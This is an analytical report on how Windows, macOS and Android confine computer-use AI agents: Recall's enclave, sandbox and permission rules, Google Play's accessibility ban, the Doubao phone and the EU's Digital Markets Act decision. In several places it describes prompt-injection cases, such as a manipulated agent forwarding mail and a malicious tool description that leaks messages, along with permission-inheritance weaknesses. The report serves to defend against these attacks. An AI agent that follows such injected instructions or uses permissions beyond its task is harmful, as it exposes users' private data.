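The reply is consistent with Microsoft's published criteria. These cover data in an enclave only if the enclave has not "explicitly shared" it, and Recall deliberately shares screenshots with the display program. They cover attacks on that program only by unauthorised processes, and software the user has started counts as authorised. On this view, malware running under the user's account has already compromised that account, whether or not Recall is installed.

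It is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to users in 2024 that the design restricted malware's attempts to "ride along" with a user's sign-in. PC Gamer reports that Hagenah told Microsoft he had made exactly this happen. "Restricts" is weaker than "prevents", and malware does now have to wait for the user to open Recall before it can take the whole database. Still, a user who read that statement would probably not have expected one sign-in to expose everything. Microsoft's argument also leaves out what an attacker gains from Recall. Malware can usually take its own screenshots, but only from the day it arrives, while Recall's database can include earlier ones.

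### Keys can stay inside, memories cannot

A program can benefit from some secrets, such as OpenSSH's signing key or the passwords in NanoClaw's vault, without ever receiving them. A screenshot, however, is useful only when someone can look at it. An agent's notes must also be readable to be useful, because they can affect an answer only after they enter the model's context, where the process that holds the context can read them.

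The enclave still protects Recall's history from other users and from a laptop thief. When another process needs the data, the protection depends on how much the enclave releases and what else can access that process. An agent looking for the user's invoice folder needs one note, not three months of screenshots, and a store could be designed to release only that note. Microsoft cites a timeout as one limit on Recall, though TechSpot reports that Hagenah disputes this defence.

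Hagenah wants Microsoft to secure the display program as well. Windows can protect a process from others running under the same account, and Recall already uses this protection for the program that holds its keys. But Microsoft classes it as an additional defence and does not promise to fix flaws in it. Running the display program under a separate account would protect it with a security boundary that Microsoft does support. Other software could still take screenshots of whatever appeared on the user's desktop, but should not be able to request the rest of the database.

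Agent accounts also provide some of this protection. A hostile tool in an agent workspace runs in a different session and under a different account from Recall's display program, so it could not carry out Hagenah's attack without another flaw in Windows. An OpenClaw plugin on a standard installation runs with the user's rights, so it does not face this obstacle.

Few people are exposed to the attack so far, because fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, according to The BL:UF. In October 2026 Microsoft was testing Context Vault, which TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes as a "reined-in alternative" to Recall. *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* (Simões, 2026) reports that the new tool abandons Recall's constant monitoring, so there should be less history for an attacker to take.

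## macOS: permissions and the Mac App Store sandbox

Windows can give an agent its own user account, but a Mac normally runs the agent under the user's account and relies on the App Sandbox and privacy permissions instead. The sandbox is a set of limits that Apple requires for new apps in the Mac App Store. Privacy permissions, which apply to apps from any source, let the user decide whether each app may see the screen, open the Documents folder or control other apps. A computer-use agent needs several of these permissions, and the sandbox blocks the most important one.

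### Inside the sandbox

When a sandboxed app starts, macOS gives it a private folder where it can read and write freely, as Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* explains. The app has no general access to the home folder. If the user picks another folder in an Open dialog, macOS extends the sandbox to everything in that folder, according to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*. How many files the app can reach therefore depends on what the user selects. *Why aren't the most useful Mac apps on the App Store?* (Panaitiu, 2021) mentions BBEdit, a text editor in the store that has new users give it access to the entire disk.

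Apple also says that a sandboxed app cannot use the accessibility interfaces that assistive software relies on, send commands to arbitrary apps, change other apps' settings, or quit other apps. It cannot simulate the user's input in Open and Save dialogs either, presumably because an app that could click there could give itself access to any folder.

### What each permission exposes

Accessibility is the broadest permission that lets an agent operate a Mac. It exists for software such as screen readers, which have to read other apps' windows and press their buttons. Panaitiu points out that an app with this permission can also record keystrokes, including passwords typed outside protected fields.

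TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) notes that many apps need the Screen Recording permission to identify and position things on the screen. An agent that works from screenshots likewise uses it to find the button it needs to click.

| Permission | What a computer-use agent can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Read other apps' windows, click and type in them | Text in open apps, and whatever the agent can open by clicking |
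| Screen Recording | Take screenshots | Everything visible on the screen |
| Input Monitoring | Detect what the user types and clicks, for example to stop when the user takes over | Keystrokes, except in protected password fields |
| Automation | Send commands directly to another app | Whatever that app lets other programs request |
| Files and folders | Open documents and save invoices | The folders the user approves |
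| Full Disk Access | Read and change protected files throughout the disk | Files, mail, messages and browsing history |

An agent that works through the screen would need Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, plus access to the invoice folder, to summarise today's mail and file the invoices. If the mail program accepts commands from other apps, the agent might need only Automation permission for that program and access to the folder, and would not have to see the rest of the screen.

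macOS asks for consent before an app opens files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. That list leaves out much of the home folder, including the usual place for programmers' SSH keys. An agent without a sandbox can generally read those keys without any prompt.

### Why full agents leave the store

Apple's engineers have repeatedly told developers that a sandboxed app cannot use the Accessibility interface to control other apps. In *I'll publish my app on App Store but it needs Accessibility Permission*, a developer asked how to get an exemption for a window manager, a program that arranges other apps' windows. The answer was that App Store apps must be sandboxed, but the developer could instead notarise the app and distribute it elsewhere.

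Notarisation is an automatic scan by Apple for malicious code. The developer also signs the app with a certificate from Apple, so macOS can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it. Neither step puts the app in a sandbox or limits what it does once the user has granted it permissions.

| | Mac App Store | Direct download, notarised |
|---|---|---|
| **Review** | Apple's reviewers examine each app, and Apple scans it for malware | Automatic scan only |
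| **Sandbox** | Required, except for some older apps | Optional |
| **Updates** | Through the store | Usually through the developer's own update software |
| **Permissions** | No control of other apps through the Accessibility interface | Any that the user grants |
| **Reach** | The app's own folder and whatever the user picks | Most of the user's files, and other apps if the user agrees |

If an agent distributed outside the Mac App Store controls the whole Mac, its update software has the same power. Panaitiu, who sells Mac apps both in the store and directly, says direct distribution requires the extra work of adding an updater, signing every version, hosting the downloads and not losing the signing key. An attacker who stole that key and took over the download site could replace the agent with a malicious version on every user's Mac.

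### Older apps and narrower routes

Some apps in the store do control other apps' windows. Apple has required the sandbox since June 2012, but apps already in the store could stay without it. Crosley (2026), in *The Mac App Store Won't Let Window Managers Exist*, gives Magnet, Moom and BetterSnapTool as examples. According to Moom's developers, quoted by the Apple commentator Gruber (2024), version 3 could stay in the store under this exemption only if they never added features, so they sell version 4 themselves. An app from the store is therefore not necessarily sandboxed, but a user can check by turning on the Sandbox column in Activity Monitor.

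No agent based on a language model is old enough for this exemption. A new store app can still do part of an agent's work, because macOS has a separate permission for sending clicks and keystrokes, distinct from Accessibility. An Apple engineer who signs as Quinn explains in *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post* that sandboxed apps may technically send and listen for such input. However, System Settings lists the permission to send input under "Accessibility".

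App Review, which approves store apps, twice rejected the clipboard manager in that discussion, saying that apps should not use accessibility features for purposes other than accessibility, although the app only sent a paste command. Quinn said he could not speak for App Review. App Review's decisions also vary. In *Does using HIDVirtualDevice rule out Mac App Store distribution?* (Magnus), one developer reports that Apple accepted an app from his personal account and rejected the same app from a company account.

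Kevin Elliott, the Apple engineer who answered Magnus, considers sending input much less dangerous when the app cannot also see what is happening on the system. An app that cannot see which window is active or where the pointer is will struggle to carry out a particular action. Screen recording would supply much of that information, and it is not on Apple's list of activities forbidden in the sandbox. A sandboxed agent that takes screenshots and clicks on what it sees may therefore be technically possible, but its developer could not count on App Store approval.

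Crosley used another method for 941 Tiles, a window manager he sells. His sandboxed app works out where each window should go and passes the plan to Shortcuts, Apple's automation program, which moves the windows with its own permissions. The user installs a companion shortcut and approves one prompt. Crosley credits the method to two earlier apps, Align and snApp. App Review rejected 941 Tiles once before approving it.

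How much protection remains depends on the shortcut, because an attacker who takes over the app can do whatever the shortcut allows, whether that is only moving windows or reading and sending mail. NanoClaw had the same danger, since a confined agent could get the host program to act on its behalf. An older workaround gives up more protection. In 2012 the developer Mark Munz planned a separate helper, downloaded outside the store, to restore features his app had lost. He conceded in MacRumors' *Apple's Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Gaining Renewed Scrutiny as Deadline Approaches* (2012) that this "sort of defeats the purpose" of the sandbox.

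Apple's own agent can use other apps in a way that other agents can't. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers* describes how, in the macOS 27.3 betas, any app can offer actions to Siri through an interface called App Intents. Siri AI can then combine these actions to carry out a request. For example, a mail app could offer "find messages" and an invoice app "file document", and neither app would need permission to control the other. The developer of a Mac App Store app can therefore supply tools to Siri AI much more easily than build a competing agent.

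### A permission belongs to an app

macOS grants a permission to an app, not to a task. According to OpenClaw's *macOS permissions*, the system recognises the app by its signature, its identifier and its location on the disk. In a single-process agent, the mail code, the PDF code and every plugin count as the same app. If the user grants Accessibility so that the agent can click a button in the mail program, a hostile plugin can click too.

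Moving each tool to a child process does not normally change which permissions apply to it. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* (TCC is the part of macOS that manages permissions), Quinn explains that macOS generally follows the chain from child to parent to find the app responsible for an action, then checks that app's permissions. On macOS 15.7.1, he granted Input Monitoring to a test app and then moved the monitoring into a child process, where it worked without a new prompt.

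There are exceptions, and the developer who asked the question could not reproduce the result. Quinn declined to explain the rules in *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC* because they are complex and subject to change. Developers therefore cannot safely assume that a child process will have its parent's permissions, or that it won't.

The usual behaviour can also surprise users. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* shows that macOS held code editors responsible for the programs that people launched from them. Similarly, an MCP server that an agent starts as a child process may be able to read the screen or click in other apps, even though the user approved only the agent. This is the divided design without sandboxes, which scored 6.5 points in the invented example, compared with 6.0 for a single process.

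A developer can instead give the permission to a small helper app with its own identity. OpenClaw recommends this over granting Accessibility to Node, the program that runs JavaScript, because every package the user runs with that copy of Node may then inherit control of the Mac. The agent loop sends click requests to the helper, and the mail and PDF tools can run in sandboxes without permission to control other apps.

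The helper must check who is calling, for example by verifying the caller's signature. Suppose the developer uses the divided design from the earlier table, at 2.6 points, but the helper accepts requests from any program and the sandboxes do not block access to it. An attacker in either tool could then use the helper to reach all the user's data, and the expected loss would rise by

2% × (100 − 40) + 3% × (100 − 10) = 3.9 points

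which brings the total back to 6.5. A good check prevents this but does not stop prompt injection, because a manipulated model's request to click "Send" still comes from the agent loop. The helper would also have to refuse certain actions, or ask the user about them.

### Does the store rule make agents safer?

Elliott gives the best reason for the rule when he explains App Review's concern that an app with the Accessibility permission "could make the computer do anything it wanted". Sandboxing such an app would achieve little, because it could still operate Finder or a web browser, which are outside the sandbox. The rule nearly kept Crosley's product out of the store, but he calls it reasonable because people can install store apps without having to trust that each one will not spy on them.

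The objection is that the rule gives the least containment to the agents that need it most. A developer who needs a single forbidden interface has to leave the store, and then the rest of the app doesn't have to be sandboxed either. The PDF converter doesn't need Accessibility, but in an agent sold outside the store it may well run with all the user's rights. Gruber (2024), in *The Mac Is a Power Tool*, argues that most apps should run in a sandbox but that users should still be able to give trusted ones full access.

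That objection is stronger against the requirement to sandbox every part of a store app than against the ban itself. Apple could admit an agent whose tools are all sandboxed and whose only exempt part is a small helper that Apple's reviewers have examined. Developers can already build this outside the store, and Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands shows that the technology exists. But nothing requires them to, and a user who downloads an agent can't easily tell whether its developer did.

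### What Apple changed in 2026

macOS 27 first tightened the protection of files. It stops apps from opening data that belongs to another developer's app, and no longer offers a prompt to allow it, as Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, reports. The user can still permit it in System Settings. Apple also moved the database of permissions out of reach of apps with Full Disk Access, according to a developer whom Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes. An attacker who took over such an app could previously have changed the user's privacy settings.

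In September the columnist Jason Aten found that Meta's Muse app for the Mac could read his messages, although he believed he had refused permission. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Meta replied that he must have granted it. On 2 October Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access, which it provides for backup software, in ways that exposed people's mail, messages and browsing history without those people fully understanding this. Apple said the risk would grow substantially as agents became more capable.

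On 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3, Apple split the single setting for apps that control the Mac into Accessibility, meant for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for automation. Under the second setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Users can also make an app ask for permission each time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

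For files, the default button now lets the user choose folders instead of granting access to the whole disk. To grant Full Disk Access, the user must confirm each kind of data separately and enter a password, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). Apps cannot tell macOS which folders they need, so developers have to give users written instructions. Tsai, who develops Mac software, would also like a read-only option, which would let an agent summarise documents without being able to damage them.

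Choosing which apps and folders an agent can access limits the damage it can do, and protects the user more than the warnings do. But a manipulated agent can still misuse any app it is allowed to control, and a user who lets it control Finder may have given it access to most of the disk.

The warnings have drawn more criticism. *macOS 27.3*, a report on the German site ifun.de, summarises the complaints of the developer Wojciech Kulik, who counted nine clicks to grant control of other apps. Kulik says this permission gives no direct access to protected files, and that the warnings confuse what it grants with what an attacker might achieve. He is right about direct access, but Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, notes that an app can reach some of the data indirectly by controlling other apps. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, complained that people wanted fewer alerts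 so that agents could work unattended, and Apple had added frightening ones. Clicking through nine steps once is probably better than answering a short prompt every week, which TidBITS found tiresome in a 2024 beta of macOS.

Apps that already had broad access keep it, so people who gave an agent access to the whole disk before November have to find the setting and change it themselves. Developers of backup and assistive software can apply for an exemption from the new steps. By early December the release was in its third beta. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that Apple has made it easier to find apps that recently requested access and has removed switches that let testers turn off some of the new protections.

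The store's written rules changed less. Apple's notices about its 2026 revisions cover subjects including spam, intimate images and features that developers hide from reviewers, but list no rule specifically for agents. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* describes the most relevant rule, from November 2025, which requires developers to get permission before they share personal data with another company's AI. This would cover a store app that sends the user's mail to a model provider. Agents that users download directly, including those with the most access, do not go through App Review, so the rule does not apply to them.

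### iPhones and iPads

Apps on every Apple device run in a sandbox by default, but Mac developers can turn it off if they sell outside the Mac App Store, as *Playing in the Mac App Sandbox* (2026) describes. Developers of ordinary iPhone and iPad apps cannot turn it off, and no permission lets one of their apps operate another by clicking and typing. The sandbox also applies to apps from the other marketplaces that Apple allows in the European Union and Japan. An agent on an iPhone therefore has to work through actions that other apps' developers choose to offer, or through online services. Android lets one app operate another, and Google controls this through its store's rules.

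## Android: Google Play's ban on autonomous use of the accessibility interface

By default, Android separates apps more thoroughly than Windows or macOS does. When a user installs an app, Android gives it its own Linux user ID and a private storage folder that other apps cannot open. Every app thus gets a separate account like those that Provos and colleagues set up by hand for OpenSSH and that Windows now creates for some agents. If the mail program and the PDF converter are separate apps, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the converter can't read the mail program's saved messages or password.

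This protection applies only between apps. If an agent's loop, mail code and PDF code are in one app, all three run under the same user ID by default. Android developers can choose to run part of an app in an isolated process without the app's permissions, which would suit a PDF converter.

### Reading other apps through the screen

The accessibility interface lets apps get around this separation. Like the Mac's Accessibility permission, it exists for screen readers and similar software. An app with this permission still can't open the mail program's private folder, but it can open the mail program, read the messages on the screen and tap "Forward", as the user would.

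Criminals have used the interface for years. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) describes many Android banking Trojans as little more than wrappers around it. These Trojans record what the user types into a banking app, often by placing a fake screen over the real one, and then approve their own payments. Malwarebytes sells phone security software, but Google gives similar reasons for restricting the interface.

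Google has tried to limit use of the accessibility interface before. In 2017 it told developers to justify their use of it or leave Google Play, but relented after they protested. Since November 2021, developers of apps for Android 12 and later have had to declare what they use the interface for.

### The rule and three examples

Google announced stricter wording for the policy in October 2025, and it took effect on 28 January 2026. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It still allows automation that follows a fixed script written by a person, if the automation has a narrow purpose the user can understand. The developer must also explain the use inside the app, obtain the user's consent and file a declaration with Google.

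The rule allows scripted macros because a person has written each step in advance. For example, a user might set up an app to open each new message from the electricity company and tap "Save attachment". No model reads the message, so hidden instructions in it can't change what the app does, but the macro will save any attachment, including a malicious one.

Google's text does not settle whether an app may use a model to fill in one form on request. For example, the user might open an expense form and have the model copy the date and amount from an invoice. The app doesn't initiate anything, and the developer has fixed its purpose, so a literal reader could argue that it does not do all three things Google prohibits. But the exception covers only static scripts, and the model's output is not scripted. A cautious developer would have the model suggest values, show them to the user and let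 the user press "Submit". The developer might not need the accessibility interface, because Android has a separate one for filling in forms. Google requires developers to use a narrower interface where possible.

A general agent clearly falls under the ban. When a user asks it to summarise today's mail and file the invoices, the model decides which apps to open and what to tap, and changes its plan based on what it reads. The ban applies even though the user started the task, because the purpose isn't narrow and the steps aren't fixed.

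The rule exempts tools whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities. The exemption does not cover general assistants, even those that sometimes help people who have difficulty using their hands. An agent built for blind users could therefore act autonomously where a general agent may not. It would be just as vulnerable to prompt injection, so the exemption reflects its users' need for it rather than a lower risk.

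### Google's reasons

Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) gives three reasons for the ban. Autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and take actions through the screen without the user's knowledge or consent. Google describes the new text as a clarification of existing rules.

These reasons explain the ban on autonomy less well than they seem to, because the policy reproduced in Google's *Preview* separately forbids changing settings without permission, working around security and privacy controls, and using the screen deceptively. The ban therefore matters mainly for apps that do none of these things, such as an honest agent that acts with its user's full consent.

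A better justification is that reviewers can read a fixed script and see what it will do, but they can't do this with a model. A model that behaves well during review may later read an e-mail containing instructions to forward the other twenty-nine. Google did not mention prompt injection in its October announcement, but has since made it central to its argument in Europe.

The rule binds only apps on Google Play. Android also lets people install apps from elsewhere, although Google has begun to require more developers of those apps to identify themselves. According to its list of policy dates, Google introduced this requirement in September 2026 for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Knowing who made an agent helps after an attack but doesn't limit what the agent can tap.

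### The block in Advanced Protection Mode

Android users can turn on Advanced Protection Mode, a set of stricter limits that disables some features. With this mode on, Android itself now denies the accessibility interface to any app that is not an accessibility tool. Agents lose access, and so do password managers and automation apps.

Malwarebytes reported the block in March 2026 and attributed it to Android 17.2. But Google's developer newsletter did not announce the arrival of Android 17 until June (Google, 2026), so the March report probably refers to the second test version of Android 17, not to a later update.

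This block should do more against malware than the store rule, because the operating system enforces it even if the author of a banking Trojan lies on the store's declaration form. It protects only people who turn the mode on, and they lose useful apps along with dangerous ones.

### What remains for agents

Agents have three other ways to work in Android apps, and Google or the phone's maker controls access to each.

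| Route | How the agent acts | Who can use it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **App Functions** | Calls functions that an app's developer has chosen to offer | Mainly Google's own assistants |
| **Computer Control** | Operates an app's screen in a separate virtual window | Google's services, such as Gemini |
| **Assistant built in by the phone's maker** | Uses whatever system permissions the maker grants | The maker and its partners |

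App Functions work much like tools in MCP or the actions that Mac apps can offer to Siri, so the agent doesn't need to be granted access to the screen.

The invented figures used earlier show the advantage. Suppose the mail program is a separate app, while the agent's own app contains the loop and the PDF converter. With the accessibility permission, an attacker who takes over the agent can reach everything the user can open. With App Functions that cover only the mail and the invoice folder, the attacker can reach 50 of the 100 points. The usual 0.5 per cent chance of an attack through the channel applies to both:

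accessibility interface: 2% × 40 + (3% + 1%) × 100 + 0.5% × 100 = 5.3 points

App Functions: 2% × 40 + (3% + 1%) × 50 + 0.5% × 100 = 3.3 points

Prompt injection widens the gap between the two figures. At the 10 per cent chance assumed before, it adds 10 points to the first and 5 to the second. The second rises less because a manipulated model with App Functions can call only the functions that apps offer. The model could still forward the user's mail if the mail app offers a function for sending.

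An app could also use App Functions to attack an agent, much as a malicious MCP server used a tool description to make an agent disclose WhatsApp messages. From 14 April 2027, Google Play will forbid developers to use App Functions to deceive or manipulate agents, bypass security controls or interfere with other apps. The rule gives Google grounds to remove such an app, but it can't stop a malicious description from entering the model's context.

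Computer Control is for apps that offer no suitable functions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes how Computer Control opens an app in a virtual window and imitates the user, who can meanwhile do something else on the phone. An agent could, for example, read a shopping list in one app and order each item in a supermarket's app. Google Play forbids other developers' agents from doing this through the accessibility interface.

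### The Doubao phone

The third route produced the best-known test of an agent with system privileges. On 1 December 2025, the Chinese phone maker ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, which came with a preview of ByteDance's Doubao assistant, for 3,499 yuan (about $495). All 30,000 phones sold out that day, according to the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 (*豆包手机二代开售*, 2026).

A user could ask Doubao to find the lowest price for a pair of shoes. The assistant opened three shopping apps in turn, read each screen, compared prices, collected coupons and put the cheapest pair in the basket, leaving only the payment to the user.

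Doubao did this with an Android permission that lets a program inject taps and swipes into any app. A program normally needs the phone maker's signing key to get this permission, and Android then treats the program as part of the operating system. The separate user IDs still kept other apps' stored files apart, but did little to protect what those apps showed on the screen.

Within days, other companies' apps began to block Doubao. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged people out when the assistant tried to operate it. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank prompted users to turn the assistant off before continuing. Caixin Global (2025) also names Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay among the apps that blocked it.

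Tencent denied singling out the phone, and Lawfare reports that the company said the phone had triggered WeChat's high-risk security controls. This is plausible, since Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) describes the blocks as a reaction to simulated human behaviour, and an app that receives an injected tap may have no reliable way to tell an assistant from a Trojan. Tencent's head, Ma Huateng, also objected to tools that record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud.

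ByteDance was the first to back down, withdrawing Doubao's ability to operate WeChat and restricting the assistant in finance, games and apps that pay rewards. It also defended users' right to have an AI act for them, according to China Daily (2025).

### Asking the apps first

The second Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026. *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the assistant now prefers functions that apps offer through MCP or through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. However, Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* describes a test feature that still uses simulated taps, alongside supported tools, to complete tasks.

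ByteDance also published a protocol that lets developers refuse automated operation of their whole app or particular pages, and gave them 30 days to respond. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that 151 apps had refused by mid-October, including WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and two rival AI apps, DeepSeek and Kimi. 虎嗅网 reported that only ByteDance's own apps worked smoothly in tests on the phone.

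The protocol lets other companies object but probably does little against an attacker. An assistant that taps still needs its system permission, so an attacker who took over the assistant could ignore the list of refusals. The protocol also allows access unless a developer objects, whereas with App Functions an agent can do nothing in an app until the app's developer offers a function.

Competition was a reason for the refusals as well as security. Tencent accounts for 66 of the apps and Alibaba for 23, according to *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Both companies are building their own agents. Tencent has let the phone maker Honor's assistant use some WeChat functions with authorisation, but 虎嗅网 says it deliberately left ByteDance out of such partnerships. Competition explains the banks' warnings less well, because a bank loses little if a customer uses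 ByteDance's assistant but may lose money if it mistakes a Trojan for an assistant.

### Protection from malware or an advantage for Gemini?

Google Play bans rival agents from operating other apps through the accessibility interface, while Google's own assistant can operate them through Computer Control. This raises the suspicion that the ban serves to protect Google's market power. George Colville of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, argues more generally in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (2026) that both companies cite security to protect their market power. He concedes that a more open system gives attackers more opportunities, but points out that desktop computers have long let users install powerful software without a general breakdown in security.

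The history supports Google's case for restricting the accessibility interface itself. Google began trying to restrict it in 2017, years before Gemini existed, and banking Trojans are a real problem. Colville's comparison with desktops is also less reassuring because Apple began to tighten the Mac's permissions in the autumn, after complaints about how much agents could read.

Google's case is weaker on its alternative, Computer Control, which has no obvious need for a Google model. Gemini reads the same hostile e-mails as any other agent, and a virtual window doesn't stop it from following instructions in them. If Google let rival agents use Computer Control under the same limits as Gemini, the ban on the accessibility interface would look like a straightforward safety measure. As long as Google reserves Computer Control for its own services, the ban also gives it a commercial advantage,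 whatever the ban's original purpose.

### The European Commission's decision

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms to give competitors the same access to a system's features as their own services have. On 16 July 2026, after six months of proceedings, the European Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must provide this access for AI on Android. The decision covers 11 features, including App Functions, Computer Control, the wake word that starts an assistant, and live data from the microphone, camera and screen. It doesn't cover the accessibility interface, so Google could comply without changing its Google Play rule.

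Google must provide the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Users will choose which assistants may use each feature.

For five of the features, including App Functions and Computer Control, Google may require an assistant to meet privacy and security standards first. Google or an independent body will certify the assistant, with a decision due within four weeks of an application.

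Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, set out the objections of Google's Android security team:

- Microphone, camera and screen data are not among the five features, so Google would have to open them to apps that nobody has certified.
- Users must have a way to bypass certification and give any app access, even to screen automation. Scammers could talk victims through the steps.
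- Independent certifiers could approve assistants without oversight by Google or the phone's maker.
- An agent with deep access can fall victim to prompt injection, and standards for securing agents are still at an early stage.

The bypass is the most convincing objection. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its prompts, and a frightened person on the phone to a supposed bank employee may approve anything. The first point is also serious, but Google's description of this access as "hidden" is doubtful because the Commission applies the same conditions for consent and awareness to rivals as to Google. Kleidermacher and Liderman also cite $442 billion in annual losses to scams, but that figure covers all scams and doesn't measure how much an agent's access would add.

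The complaint about certifiers looks overstated. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal analysis of the decision, finds that Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke any certification and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm. Its own criticism is the opposite, that the decision leaves Google too much control over its competitors. One criterion requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but the decision sets no measurable test for this.

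Twelve outside security specialists signed Google's statement. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they have relevant experience but might also gain business from stricter certification. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google argues instead for letting phone makers vet the assistants they build in. The Doubao phone shows a weakness in that arrangement, because ZTE had a commercial interest in the assistant it was vetting and its approval did not persuade the banks.

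The Commission maintains that its measures contain robust safeguards. On 29 September, Google announced that it had appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the decision would weaken vital protections on Android, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. It also asked the court for a temporary suspension. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper*, by the law firm Macfarlanes (2 November 2026), cites public reports that this request concerns only a separate decision on sharing search data. If so, the Android timetable continues during the appeal, and Google must publish its draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027.
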